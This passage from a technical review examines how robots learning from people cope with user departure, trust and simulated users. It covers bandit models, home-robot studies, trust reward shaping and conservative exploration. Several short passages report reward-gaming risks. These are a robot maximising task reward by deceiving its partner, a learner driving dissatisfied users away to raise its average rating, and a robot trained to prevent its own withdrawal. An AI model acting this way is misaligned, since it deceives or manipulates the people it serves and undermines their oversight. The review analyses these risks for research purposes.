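For the uniform example with γ = 0.9, this gives about 0.24, less than half the earlier value. Between the two extremes, where people have a stable tolerance with some daily variation, the best policy generally raises the action over time and is too hard to compute. A constant action comes close to it if the variation is very small or very large.

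### When a dissatisfied person may stay

In a softer version of the model, a user whose tolerance the system has exceeded stays with probability p. The system earns nothing at that step but learns that it went too far. Exploration can then pay. Take γ = 0.9 and a user who has stayed at 0.5, which is worth 5 in total if the system never changes it. Trying 0.6 and going back to 0.5 if it fails is worth

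$$0.8\times 6 + 0.2\times p\times 0.9\times 5 = 4.8 + 0.9p$$

This exceeds 5 when p is above about 0.22, so a modest chance of a second try justifies the experiment even if most dissatisfied users leave without warning.

The best policy in this version narrows down the user's tolerance, then settles on a constant action while the tolerance is still uncertain, which Johari and Schmit call partial learning. In their example with p = 0.5, the policy never comes close to 0.9 for a user who would tolerate 0.9. Learning stops early even when nobody ever leaves, because at some point a more precise estimate is worth less than the reward at risk. The first action should be bolder than the best constant action if dissatisfied users nearly always stay, and more cautious if they nearly always leave and the future matters enough.

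A person standing beside a robot usually gives more warning before leaving than a newsletter reader does, such as by frowning, stepping back or telling the robot to slow down. If the robot can detect these signs and respond to them, p is probably high enough for some exploration. If it misses them, the effect is the same as if the person had left without warning.

### What a system can learn from people who stay

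In *Modeling Attrition in Recommender Systems with Departing Bandits* (2022), Ben-Porat, Cohen and colleagues study a system that recommends articles to one user after another. Users belong to hidden types with different tastes. They always stay for the next article if they click on the current one, but may leave for good if they don't. The model represents leaving as a move to an absorbing state.

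If all users are of one type, the best choice is the category with the highest value of

$$\frac{P}{\Lambda\,(1-P)}$$

where P is the probability of a click and Λ is the probability that a user who does not click leaves. The ratio is also the average number of clicks before departure. Applied to handovers, it can favour the less reliable method. Suppose a fast handover succeeds 80% of the time, but half of its failures drive the person away. A slow one succeeds 70% of the time, and only a tenth of its failures do. The fast handover yields 0.8/(0.5 × 0.2) = 8 successes before the person leaves, and the slow one about 23.

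With two types of user, the best choice can change during the interaction, because a user who stays reveals something about their type. In one example, 40% of users are type x and 60% are type y, and every user leaves the first time they do not click.

| | Type x clicks | Type y clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Category 1 | 50% | 28% |
| Category 2 | 40% | 39% |

The best policy starts with category 2, which suits most users. Each click makes type x slightly more likely, and at about the seventh recommendation the policy switches to category 1. In this case, the gain over always recommending category 2 is less than 0.0001 clicks per user, on an average of 0.65. But Ben-Porat and colleagues point out that a system that never switches loses that amount with every new user, so its regret grows in proportion to the number of users.

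The algorithm applies optimistic exploration to whole policies, giving each user one from a short list, such as "category 2 for four recommendations, then category 1". Regret over T users grows roughly with the square root of T, so the average loss per user shrinks. The proof covers a single user type with any departure probabilities, or two types and two categories where users leave at the first failure. Achieving low regret with more than two categories, or with two types who may stay after a failure, was an open problem.

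*Exploration, Exploitation, and Engagement in Multi-Armed Bandits with Abandonment* (Yang, Liu and Ying, 2022) models users who leave only temporarily, as people do when they close a video app. The chance that a user ends a visit depends on whether they liked the current item and the one before it, and is higher after worse experiences. The best policy would always show the best item, but it is unknown which item that is.

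Their algorithm explores more when the user is in a good mood. If the user liked the last item, it adds the usual exploration bonus to each item's average reward. If they disliked it, it subtracts the same amount, which favours items that have reliably done well. Regret grows only logarithmically with the number of visits, provided that a poor choice does at least as much harm after a disliked item as after a liked one.

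Trying a less reliable item can do much more harm after a disliked item than after a liked one. Suppose a user ends the visit only after two disliked items in a row, the best item pleases them 90% of the time, and another pleases them 80% of the time. By the formulas of Yang and colleagues, trying the second item right after a liked one reduces the number of liked items over the rest of the visit by one on average, compared with ten if it is tried right after a disliked one.

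### What carries over to robots

All three models describe online services and are supported only by proofs and simulations, with no data from people using a robot. They assume that the system can detect when someone has left, but a home robot may be unable to distinguish an owner who has given up on it from one who is on holiday. They also assume that people are free to leave, which is not true of workers who have to use a robot.

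Two pieces of advice seem likely to carry over to human-robot interaction because they depend only on the chance that the person will leave. A robot should experiment after a success and return to familiar behaviour after a failure. It should also prefer actions with milder failures, even if they fail somewhat more often. These are reasonable hypotheses, but no experiment with robot users supports either.

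The theorem against exploration applies less well to robots. In Johari and Schmit's model, the reward for each action is known and only the user's tolerance is unknown. A robot usually has to learn which of several handovers is best, and it can compare two gentle ones without testing the person's tolerance. The theorem is therefore a reason to avoid pushing people until they object, but not to avoid all trial and error.

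### Robots that people stopped using at home

People do abandon robots. For *Why Do They Refuse to Use My Robot?* (2017), De Graaf, Ben Allouch and Van Dijk placed 70 robots in homes for six months and asked people why they refused to use them or stopped. They concluded that a robot has to be enjoyable and easy to use to win people over at first, and useful to keep them in the longer term.

The robot was Karotz, a 30-centimetre plastic rabbit that read out news, weather and reminders. In a related interview study, *A phased framework for long-term user acceptance of interactive technology* (De Graaf, Ben Allouch and Van Dijk, 2017), the number of people interviewed fell as follows:

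| Time after the robot arrived | People interviewed |
|---|---|
| First day | 21 |
| Two weeks | 18 |
| One month | 17 |
| Two months | 13 |
| Six months | 7 |

Some of these people had stopped using the robot, though others may have dropped out of the interviews for different reasons. Ten of the fourteen dropped out after the first month, when the novelty had worn off. One student who was still taking part at six months called the robot a toy that "at a certain point … becomes boring". Early on, people also complained about applications that did not work and about noise at night.

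Karotz did not learn by trial and error, so the study is not evidence that exploration drives people away. Boredom is even an argument for some exploration. A robot that keeps repeating one acceptable behaviour avoids early mistakes, but it may lose people later because it never becomes more useful or interesting. The models above leave out this risk because in them a user stays indefinitely as long as the system respects their tolerance.

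Departures can also make a robot appear to be improving when it isn't. In *Long-term evaluation of a social robot in real homes* (De Graaf, Ben Allouch and Van Dijk, 2016), people's opinions of the robot fell at first and later rose. The researchers compare this to the mere-exposure effect, in which people come to like things as they get used to them. But in the interview study, De Graaf and colleagues noted that the remaining participants were more positive about the robot's benefits once those who rejected it had left. Suppose five people rate a robot 4 out of 10 and five rate it 8. If the first five leave, the average rises from 6 to 8 without anyone changing their mind. A robot that learns from the average rating of its current users could get a higher reward by driving dissatisfied users away. Designers can prevent this by continuing to include people who have left in the average, with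 a reward of zero.

Some people stop using a robot without rejecting it. *The robot that stayed* describes families who kept a robot after they stopped actively using it, partly because they were emotionally attached to it. Someone who still likes the robot may be willing to try it again, so their departure may not be an absorbing state.

### Spreading the cost over many users

One way to handle departures is to learn from many people, as the robot guide in the shopping mall did, so that losing one person does not end the learning. Johari and Schmit also analyse this case, and show that when the system serves n users one after another and knows neither the distribution of their tolerances nor the rewards, its regret grows roughly with the square root of n.

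In their simulations with 2,000 users, the most successful strategy measured the exact tolerance of the first 110 and then used a constant action near 0.5 for everyone else. In practice, the only way to measure someone's tolerance exactly is to push a little harder each time until they leave, so this strategy would drive away all 110. It would then lose about half of the other 1,890, for a total of roughly 1,055 departures, compared with 1,000 for a system that knew the distribution of tolerances from the start.

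Learning therefore adds only about 55 departures, or 3% of all users. This strongly favours pooling, at least for a company with thousands of customers. But the harm falls entirely on the people who leave during learning, because they never benefit from what the system learned from them. Most of the remaining departures occur because the objective allows half of all users to leave, which more data will not change.

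Many robots also have few users. A household robot serves perhaps four people, and data from other robots in its fleet helps only where those people are similar to other users.

### Rewarding the robot for trust

Another response is to let the robot take trust into account. *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Yang and Shi, 2023) reviews problems with the two ways of doing this.

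Designers can add an estimate of the person's trust to the state, so that the robot predicts how its actions will change that trust and the person's behaviour. The reward still depends only on the task. In earlier experiments with people, robots that planned this way sometimes reduced trust, because the best action for the task was not the best for trust. Further analysis showed that a robot could maximise its task reward by deceiving its partner.

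The alternative is to reward trust directly. According to Guo and colleagues, robots that pursued only trust did worse at the task. A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose a robot can bring coffee, which succeeds 80% of the time and is worth 1, or a spoon, which succeeds 99% of the time and is worth 0.1. If a failure counts three times as much as a success, trust settles at 0.57 for coffee and 0.97 for spoons. With a bonus of twice the trust level, the average reward per delivery is

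$$\text{coffee: } 0.80 + 2\times 0.57 = 1.94\qquad \text{spoon: } 0.10 + 2\times 0.97 = 2.04$$

The robot brings spoons all day. People trust it, and they still have to fetch their own coffee.

Guo and colleagues limit this effect by rewarding changes in trust instead of its level. The bonus at each step is

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where Φ is a score that rises with trust, s is the state before the step and s′ the state after it. When the bonuses are discounted and added up, all the intermediate terms cancel. Over N steps, the robot receives only $\gamma^N\Phi$ for the final state minus Φ for the first, so it cannot collect the same bonus again and again for staying trusted. The bonus therefore costs the task at most $\gamma^N$ times the difference between the highest and lowest possible final scores. If Φ ranges from 0 to 5, with γ = 0.9 and ten steps, the robot gives up at most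 0.35 × 5 = 1.7 of its total task reward.

In a simulated search-and-rescue mission, this method increased trust with little loss in task performance. The simulated person followed Guo and Yang's trust model, the same one the robot used for planning, so the result doesn't show that the method works when the robot's model of what builds trust is wrong. The interaction also lasts a fixed number of rounds, and the person cannot end it early.

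If the model does include departure, the robot has a reason to keep people satisfied even without a bonus for trust, because it receives no reward once they leave. Designers then don't have to choose the size of a bonus, but the robot benefits from keeping the person whether or not it does them any good. *Beyond Usability* (2026), an eight-week study of robots in the homes of autistic children, illustrates this risk. Continued use reduced the children's anxiety but did not consistently help them socially. When the researchers withdrew the robot, several children approached other people more often and became better at recognising emotions. The sample was modest, and the children may have improved for other reasons. But if withdrawing the robot did help them, a robot trained to prevent departure would have tried to prevent that withdrawal.

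## How well simulated people can replace real ones

A robot learning to serve hot drinks can make thousands of mistakes with a simulated person without burning anyone or trying their patience. Whether what it learns also works with real people depends on how closely the simulated ones resemble them.

### Why people are harder to simulate than floors

A four-legged robot can learn to walk in simulation because engineers know the equations of motion and can measure most of the quantities in them, such as the mass of each leg. They randomly vary the rest during training, such as floor friction, so that the robot learns a gait that works across the whole range. Akalin and Loutfi describe this randomisation as one way to bridge the gap between simulation and reality. Bridging that gap takes care even when the unknowns are only physical. In *i-Sim2Real*, Abeyruwan, Graesser and colleagues (2022)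 trained a robot arm to play table tennis and found that nothing it learned in simulation worked on the real arm unless the simulator included sensor delays.

A floor doesn't respond differently because of what the robot did to it yesterday, but a person may. To replace a real person completely, a simulated one would need to do four things:

- **React to the robot**, for example by stepping aside or pulling back a hand.
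- **Differ from other simulated people** as much as real people differ from each other.
- **Change over time**, as people do when they get used to a robot.
- **Respond socially**, which includes becoming annoyed, losing trust and deciding to stop.

Engineers have no equations for human behaviour that compare with the laws of motion. Randomising simulated people adds variety, but only in traits that designers have thought of. If the simulator has no variable for annoyance, varying everything else will not produce an annoyed person. Coverage also falls as the number of relevant traits grows. Suppose a real person has a 95% chance of falling within the simulated range for each trait, such as walking speed or reach, independently of the others. The simulation then covers 86% of people if three traits matter, but only 36% if twenty do.

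### Four kinds of simulated person

The simplest human behaviour model replays a recording of someone's movements, such as the recording of a worker in Thumm and Althoff's experiments. Each movement is realistic because a person once made it, but the recording does not react to the robot, so the simulated person will walk into a robot arm that a real person would have avoided.

A rule-based model calculates a person's movements from equations that researchers write by hand. The social force model, a common choice for pedestrians, treats a person as a particle that accelerates towards a goal while other people push it away:

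$$m\,\frac{dv}{dt} = m\,\frac{v_{d}-v}{\tau} + \sum_{\text{others}} f$$

Here m is the person's mass, v is their velocity, v_d is their preferred velocity, and τ sets how quickly they adjust. The main part of each push f has size $A\,e^{(r-d)/B}$, where d is the distance between the two people's centres, r is the sum of their radii, and A and B set the strength and range. With A = 2,000 newtons, B = 8 centimetres and r = 60 centimetres, the push is about 13 newtons at a distance of 1 metre and 164 newtons at 80 centimetres. If the robot counts as one of the others, the pedestrian reacts to it. But the push depends only on the present situation, so it is the same whether the robot has been considerate so far or has just hit the pedestrian.

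Researchers can also fit a model of human behavior to data, usually with a neural network. Such a model reacts to the robot only if its inputs include the robot's movements. Even then, it may have learned from recordings of people interacting with other people rather than robots.

The fourth kind uses a large language model, which receives a description of a person and a goal and writes what that person would say. The model responds to each thing the system says and can express annoyance, but a robot cannot learn from text alone where someone's hand will be.

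| Kind of model | Example | Does it react to the robot? |
|---|---|---|
| Replayed motion | A recording of someone using a wrench | No |
| Rule-based | A pedestrian driven by social forces | Yes, if the robot is visible to it |
| Rule-based | A giver whose hand follows a fixed curve | No |
| Learned from data | A giver whose hand repeats learned movements | No |
| Learned from data | A giver whose hand responds to the taker's hand | Yes |
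| Language-model role-play | A customer who wants to change a flight | Yes, in words |

### Choosing a simulated partner by its realism

Jiang and colleagues tested the seemingly natural approach of training a robot with the model that most resembles real people. Their two tasks were driving on a motorway and taking an object from someone's hand.

One study used eight models of drivers. Three were rule-based (Gipps, Krauß and IDM), three were neural networks, and two accelerated at random. The study also used six models of a person handing over a baton. Two moved the hand along a straight line or part of an ellipse, and a third, a dynamic movement primitive (DMP) model, generated movements similar to recorded ones. These three did not react to the person taking the baton, but the other three, all neural networks, did.

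The researchers trained a separate robot policy with each model, repeating the training three times. They then tested every policy against all the models for its task and scored it by its average reward. For the tests, they rebuilt each model from recordings they had not used for the training version. The driving data came from 60 recordings of German motorways, and the handover data from twelve pairs of people.

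Next, they measured how closely each model's behaviour matched the human recordings. One metric, the Fréchet distance, compares the average and spread of the simulated movements with those of the real ones. Others measured how densely the simulated movements clustered around real ones, how much of the real variety they covered, or how closely features such as acceleration matched.

If a designer used one of these metrics to choose a training model, the cost of the choice would be

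$$\text{regret} = \frac{R_{\text{best}} - R_{\text{chosen}}}{R_{\text{best}} - R_{\text{worst}}}$$

where R is the score of the policy trained with a given model. This is a different quantity from the regret of an exploring robot, which adds up over many interactions. Suppose the best policy scores 20, the worst scores 10, and the one trained with the most realistic model scores 14. The regret is then 0.6. A regret of 0 means that the metric picked the best training model, and 1 means that it picked the worst.

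| Realism metric | Regret in driving | Regret in handovers |
|---|---|---|
| Fréchet distance | 0.00 to 0.85 | 1.00 in all 14 configurations |
| Coverage of real variety | 0.00 to 0.61 | 1.00 in 13 of 14 configurations |
| Density near real movements | 0.01 to 0.85 | 0.00 to 0.07 |
| Match in acceleration | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| Average match across features | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The ranges arise because Jiang and colleagues summarised the movements in several ways before comparing them, and the choice of summary often changed which model looked most realistic. No metric led to a good training model for both tasks in every configuration. Choosing by the average match across features led to the best driver model but the worst giver model.

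The Fréchet distance's 14 failures out of 14 are weaker evidence against it than they seem, because the published scores imply that it selected the DMP model every time. The researchers also thought this model looked more human than most. Its poor result doesn't seem to be due to its failure to react to the taker, because the elliptical model didn't react either and appears to have been one of the better training partners.

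In driving, a neural network seems to have been the best training partner, judging by the scores, even though it drove badly. When it controlled the simulated cars, it crashed in 63% of cases and left the road in 75%, while the rule-based drivers almost never crashed. Jiang and colleagues suggest that difficult partners may teach a policy to cope with more situations. This benefit seems to have a limit, because training with the two random drivers, which crashed in 91% and 98% of cases, produced poor policies.

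The scoring may have favoured training with bad drivers, because it gave all eight test models equal weight and five of them were of types that crashed in more than 40% of cases. Surviving among such drivers matters less on a real motorway.

When Jiang and colleagues tested the policies only against the IDM driver, the policy trained with that driver earned an average reward of 26.9, and policies trained with five of the other driver models all earned more. So even a designer who knew which simulated driver the robot would meet might do better to train with a different one.

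The study's most important limitation is that it tested the policies only with simulated partners, in both driving and handovers. It is good evidence that realism metrics do not reliably predict how a policy will perform with other simulated people. How well they predict performance with real people, which is what a designer needs to know, remains an open question.

### Robots among simulated pedestrians

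According to Tang and colleagues, hand-written models have worked well enough in one area, navigation through crowds. *A Comparative Study of Human Motion Models in Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Van Der Meer, Garulli and colleagues, 2025) compared three of these models: the social force model, the headed social force model and ORCA. The headed version adds the direction a person is facing and limits walking sideways or backwards. In ORCA, each pedestrian works out which velocities would avoid a collision within a set time and picks the one closest to the velocity they want.

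The researchers trained three learning algorithms with each type of pedestrian in three settings: people crossing a circle, people walking towards the robot in a corridor, and a mixture of both. This produced 27 policies. Each policy took 10,000 attempts and about 23 hours to train on an ordinary processor. At roughly 20 seconds per attempt, training one policy with five real pedestrians would have required them to walk for more than 50 hours.

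The most successful algorithm learned how much attention to give each pedestrian. Its policies reached their goal in almost every test, even when they were trained with five pedestrians and tested with 25. Whenever one of the 27 policies failed, the robot had run out of time rather than hit someone.

Earlier work had found that results could change dramatically when a robot was tested with a different type of simulated pedestrian than it had trained with. In this study, the type used in the tests made little difference to the best algorithm, and the type used in training mattered more. Robots trained with headed pedestrians took the shortest routes. Those trained with the basic social force model spent more time at least 50 centimetres from people and moved more smoothly. Those trained with ORCA moved most abruptly, especially in dense crowds, and their policies transferred worst to the other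 two types.

A policy can handle pedestrians whose equations weren't used in its training, which is encouraging, but the three types are closely related. Van Der Meer and colleagues show this by writing all three in a common form. Their pedestrians are all discs of the same size that head for a goal and avoid collisions. None stops to film the robot or lets a child climb on it, so success with all three is weak evidence that the policy would work on a shopping street.

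The simulated pedestrians also could not see the robot during training. They avoided each other, but the robot had to do all the work of avoiding them. In the tests, the pedestrians could see the robot. Training with less accommodating people than those in the tests seems to have done no harm here, and it is a safer error than training a robot to expect everyone to get out of its way.

Real pedestrians adjust to what they think a robot will do. *Efficient and Trustworthy Social Navigation Via Explicit and Implicit Robot-Human Communication* (2018) recorded four people crossing paths with a real robot, after telling each person whether it would slow down for them or ignore them. A model fitted to these recordings predicted people's movements better than a social force model the researchers had used before. The sample is small, and the comparison covers only this situation. Fitting the model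 also required putting real people in front of a real robot, which simulation is meant to avoid.

### From simulated to real table tennis players

The table tennis robot of Abeyruwan and colleagues is better evidence, because real people played with the robot when it was using its finished policies. The robot and the person tried to keep a rally going for as long as possible.

1. A person hit balls across the table while the robot stood still.
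2. The researchers reduced these shots to 16 numbers: the smallest and largest values of the ball's starting position, its velocity, and where it landed.
3. The robot practised in simulation, returning balls drawn at random from within those ranges.
4. It then played with the person and continued to learn.
5. The researchers updated the 16 numbers with the person's new shots and sent the robot back to the simulator. It went through simulation and real play three times in all.

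The finished robots kept rallies going for 22 hits on average and 150 at best. This is impressive for such a crude human model, which leaves out spin, tiredness and any connection between one shot and the next. The model doesn't react to the robot during a rally, but later versions include people's reactions indirectly because they used shots that people had played to the robot.

Abeyruwan and colleagues compared this method of repeated updates with training once in simulation and then learning from the same amount of real play. Repeated updates made rallies about 70% longer for beginners and 175% longer for intermediate players. For the one advanced player, the simpler method worked much better. The researchers could not fully explain this, but they suspect that the robot had learned to play fast and then could not handle the even faster, spinning balls that came back. Because the advanced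 player's rallies were so long, repeated updates lengthened rallies by only about 9% on average across all players.

The updated model also helped the robot play with people it had not trained with. With them, the robot kept about 70% of its performance, while the robot trained by the simpler method kept about 30%.

The researchers also trained a new policy from the start with the final human model that the repeated updates had produced. For beginners and intermediate players, the new policy did about as well as the original with only 35% of the real play. Having that human model at the outset would have saved roughly two-thirds of each person's time with the learning robot.

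The sample was small, however, with only five players, four of whom co-wrote the paper. Training and testing all the policies took about 20 hours per person, which few ordinary users would accept. Players may also have improved during that time, although the researchers reduced this problem by testing the policies at the end without telling players which was which. Table tennis also suits simulation unusually well. The most important thing to simulate about the partner is where they hit the ball, which cameras can measure, and after a bad shot the players can just start another rally.

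### Simulated trust

Simulating trust is harder because no camera can record it. *Trust Learning for Initiating Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Park and Park, 2020) avoided part of the problem by combining a simulated robot with a real person. The person sat at a computer and watched a simulated humanoid robot approach a figure that represented them. A webcam recorded their facial expressions, and they could press a button to say whether the robot was allowed to come closer. The robot learned to move to within 50 centimetres, which it would need to do to take someone's temperature.

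The reward rose for about 300 attempts and then levelled off near the value for a successful approach. Park and Park take this as evidence that the robot learned a "trust policy", but they did not measure trust. The robot used the person's expression to choose its movements, but the reward depended on distance and on permission to approach. Without permission, the reward at each step was 10 × (target distance − actual distance), in metres. This was −15 at 2 metres and −5 at 1 metre, so the robot got a higher reward for moving closer even to someone who had not given permission.

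Their report does not give the number of people who took part or compare the results with those from a physical robot. It leaves testing and further training with real interactions for future work. This method can protect people from injury while the robot explores, but someone still has to sit through hundreds of attempts. People may also react less strongly to a robot on a screen than to one approaching them.

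*Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* replaces the person completely. Its simulated workers, in teams of two to ten, have numerical levels of trust and stress that change as robots succeed or fail at tasks. The paper compares the simulation with the meta-analysis in which a robot's performance was the strongest predictor of trust, with a correlation of 0.60. The simulated correlation fell within the published range for four of eight factors, and the simulation ranked the factors in nearly the published order, with a rank correlation of 0.83.

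This validation is weaker than it looks. Three of the eight target values are tied at 0.45 and three more at 0.22, so the simulation had at most four distinct values to rank. The paper also gives inconsistent counts of the studies in the meta-analysis, 69 in one place and 142 in another. More importantly, a correlation across studies does not show how one person's trust changes from one event to the next, which is what a robot would need to learn from a simulated user.

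Some of the simulated trust results were also strange. According to the paper, research on real people suggests that failures reduce trust about 1.5 times as much as successes raise it. In the simulations, the overall ratio was between 0.07 and 0.55, so successes affected trust more than failures did. The least reliable robot completed only 33% of its tasks but earned the highest trust, 73 on average. The paper's interpretation is that people can trust a robot too much, but it could equally be that the simulated workers forgive too easily.

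Guo and Yang's trust model has better support because they tested it against individual people's ratings over time. But the ratings were of simulated drones, so applying the model to a robot that bumps into someone, or to a person who can leave, would go beyond the data.

### Language models as simulated users

Language models seem promising for simulating social responses because they have learned from a lot of writing by annoyed and distrustful people. But the best tests of how well they imitate users come from text conversations, not from interactions with robots.

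*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a benchmark in which an automated agent handles airline and retail requests from a customer, usually played by a language model. It compares 451 people with 31 language-model simulators playing the customer in the same 165 tasks.

They scored each simulator from 0 to 100 by averaging six measures. Four covered customers' behaviour: their style, how much information they gave at once, how they asked for clarification, and how they reacted to errors. The other two compared real and simulated customers on the agent's success rate and on the ratings they gave. The score for each behaviour was twice the smaller of its frequencies among real and simulated customers, divided by the sum of the two. If people complained in 10% of conversations and a simulator in 2%, the simulator would score 33 out of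 100 for that behaviour.

The best simulator scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7. The simulated customers were too cooperative and too similar to each other. They gave all their details at the start, and when the agent made a mistake, they tended to quietly try something else, whereas people objected. The agent therefore succeeded more often with simulated customers than with real people. The simulators also gave higher ratings than people did. GPT-5.1, for example, overrated the agent's overall quality by 18% of the scale.

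Newer language models may not solve this. Zhou and colleagues found that, outside the GPT series, more capable models did not reliably imitate users better. Four models that other researchers had trained specifically to imitate people scored between 47 and 67, below the best general-purpose models. The true gap could also be larger than the one measured, because the human participants were paid to play customers and were probably more patient than someone who has really lost a suitcase.

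*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) reports a similar problem with coding and writing tasks. There was a large gap between the range of behaviour of all 24 simulators together and that of real users. The simulators missed some common behaviours and showed others that real users did not. Combining pairs of simulators with different strengths was a first step towards closing the gap. Such comparisons are recent, and *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) noted that few studies had directly compared how simulated and real users behave.

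These results matter for robots because they concern the responses that models of movement leave out. A robot that trained with a user who never lost patience would learn that its mistakes have few consequences. However, none of these studies involved a robot, so they cannot show how well a language model would predict someone's reaction to a clumsy handover.

### The circularity objection

Simulation also faces a more basic difficulty, which Abeyruwan and colleagues call a "chicken and egg problem". To model how people react to a robot, researchers need data on people reacting to it. The robot must already behave fairly sensibly while they collect that data, because people treat a competent robot differently from one that moves at random. But researchers were relying on the simulation to train a sensible policy.

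Researchers can record people interacting with each other instead of with a robot, as in the data that Jiang and colleagues used, but they then have to assume that someone hands a baton to a robot in the same way as to a person.

The objection is strongest when it comes to people giving up on a robot, because researchers can only learn when this happens by letting some people give up. Suppose that 10% of dropped mugs make a person stop using the robot for good. Estimating that rate to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, would take about 138 dropped mugs, and about 14 people would leave. Researchers would need to repeat this for every kind of failure that people might respond to differently.

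A simulated person may only have to be good enough to get the robot started. The table tennis robot began with a description of a player who had never faced a robot. That was enough to make real play possible, which then improved the description. The best navigation policies coped with unfamiliar types of pedestrian, and some unrealistic simulated drivers were useful training partners. If designers vary the simulated people widely enough, the robot may learn a policy that works tolerably with a real person and needs only some further practice.

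This reply is largely convincing for physical movement. The circularity is also easier to overcome when data from some people helps the robot work with others, as when the table tennis robot kept 70% of its performance with new players. The first users still bear more of the burden than later ones.

Varying the simulated people helps much less with social responses, because it works only if some of them can respond in the relevant way. In a simulator where nobody ever leaves, for instance, a robot would learn to prefer the fast handover from the earlier example, because it succeeds more often than the slow one. If real people are much more likely to leave after a fast handover fails, the robot would lose them sooner. Simulating more people with different arms and walking speeds would not correct the mistake, because none of them would leave either.

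Designers could make simulated people less patient than they expect real people to be, much as Van Der Meer and colleagues trained their robots with pedestrians who never made room. The robot might be more cautious than necessary, but it could become less so as it learned about the actual person. None of these experiments tested this approach for annoyance or distrust, and designers would still have to guess which actions annoy people.

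## What the first-interaction requirement demands

The case against learning online with users ends in a demand: the robot must behave acceptably before it starts to learn from them. Stated exactly, the demand is

$$\Pr\left(q_{i,t}\ge m_i\right)\ \ge\ 1-\delta\qquad\text{for every person } i \text{ and every interaction } t=1,2,3,\ldots$$

Here q is the quality of an interaction, m_i is the minimum acceptable quality for person i, and δ is a small probability of falling below that minimum. Good experiences for other people cannot make up for one person's bad first handover, and neither can better handovers later.

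The requirement lets a robot explore by trying uncertain actions, provided even their bad outcomes are very likely to stay above the minimum, as was probably true of the mug robot's twelve handovers. The robot doesn't have to learn, since repeating the same acceptable handover forever would also meet the requirement. But the minimum has to include doing the task, or a robot that never hands over the mug would pass too.

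As with safety limits, a small risk adds up over repeated handovers. If δ is 1%, a person who takes a hundred mugs has a 63% chance of at least one bad handover.

Testing is awkward because each person can meet the robot for the first time only once. If 300 new people each take a mug and none has a bad handover, the testers can be 95% confident that the average risk at a first meeting is below 1%. But if the robot always failed people with a hand tremor, who make up one user in 200, it would still pass this test about 22% of the time, despite breaking the requirement with each of them.

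### Weaker guarantees

Several properties that researchers prove or measure sound similar to this requirement, but a robot can have any of them and still fail it.

| Property | What it means | A robot that has it but fails the requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Convergence to a good policy | The robot eventually behaves well | It drops its first 200 mugs and never drops another |
| Good average performance | Reward is high when averaged over people and interactions | It serves 98 people perfectly and always spills on the other two |
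| Safe policy improvement | A new policy is very probably no worse on average than the old one | It reduces its spills from one mug in five to one in six |
| Zero-shot coordination | The robot works well with a new partner without practising together | It does well at the first meeting, then tries a strange grip at the tenth |

Of the four, zero-shot coordination is the closest to the requirement at the first meeting. But it describes the policy the robot starts with, which will soon change if the robot keeps learning. It is also stricter than the requirement, because a first handover can be acceptable without being good.

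Constrained Markov decision processes, which limit the expected total cost, have a related shortcoming. *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2023) explains that they constrain the optimal policy, while conservative exploration constrains the learning algorithm itself.

### Saving up reward before exploring

In conservative exploration, a robot has a known baseline policy and may never fall too far behind what that baseline would have earned. *Conservative Bandits* (2016) illustrates the idea with a company that wants to try new versions of its website but will give up at most 10% of the revenue from the existing one. The constraint is

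$$\sum_{s=1}^{t} X_s\ \ge\ (1-\alpha)\sum_{s=1}^{t} X_{s,0}\qquad\text{for every } t$$

where X_s is the reward the learner earned at interaction s, X_{s,0} is what the baseline would have earned, and α is the fraction that the designers are willing to lose. The left side minus the right side is the budget, which must never drop below zero.

Suppose the baseline handover earns 0.8 and the robot must keep 90% of that, or 0.72 per handover. An untested handover may earn 0.

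| Handovers so far | Total reward | Minimum allowed | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 baseline | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| 9 baseline | 7.20 | 6.48 | 0.72 |
| 9 baseline and 1 that earned 0 | 7.20 | 7.20 | 0 |

The robot therefore needs nine baseline handovers before each exploratory one. This number is (1 − α)/α regardless of the baseline's reward, so it rises to 19 if the robot must keep 95% of that reward and to 99 if it must keep 99%. At ten handovers a day, a robot that must keep 90% could make one exploratory handover daily, so 353 trials of a single alternative would take almost a year.

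These figures assume that every exploratory handover earns nothing. If the new handover earns 0.7 instead, it uses only 0.02 of the budget, so after the first nine baseline handovers the robot could make about four exploratory ones for every further baseline one. If designers can guarantee in advance that an untested handover earns at least 0.6, the robot needs two baseline handovers before its first experiment instead of nine.

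### What conservative exploration still permits

A conservative robot has no budget at the start, so it begins with the baseline, and its first interaction is only as acceptable as the baseline. If the baseline spills one mug in five, the robot will spill one in five on its first day, and the constraint allows it to do somewhat worse later.

The robot also has to know how well the baseline performs. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) first assumes the baseline's reward is known, which is reasonable for a company with records of its own strategy, and then extends the method to a baseline whose reward is unknown. A robot meeting a stranger has records only from other people. A handover with an average reward of 0.8 may get 0.9 with most people and 0.2 with someone who cannot close their hand. The records may also reveal little about alternatives to the baseline, because they cover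 only what the baseline did.

More seriously, the constraint lets good handovers offset a disaster. After nine good handovers, the robot may spill hot coffee in someone's lap on the tenth, because the total is still high enough. Scoring a scald at −50 instead of 0 only raises the number of good handovers required before a scald is allowed from nine to 634. If all users share one total, the person scalded may be meeting the robot for the first time. A separate total for each person would at least keep that person's first nine handovers free of experiments.

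Researchers have proposed stricter constraints. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023) applies the limit to every episode, meaning each complete attempt at the task, so the robot can no longer save up reward early and spend it later. This is close to the first-interaction requirement, but the limit applies to expected reward. Suppose the robot chooses the untested handover at random one time in ten. Its expected reward is

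$$0.9\times 0.8 + 0.1\times 0 = 0.72$$

so it stays within the 90% limit from the very first handover, and one new user in ten gets the handover that earns nothing.

*Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) removes this loophole by applying the limit to the action chosen in each round. A robot could then never choose a handover with an expected reward below 0.72. But it could still choose a handover that fails for one person in ten, because a reward of 1 for each success and 0 for each failure gives an expected reward of 0.9.

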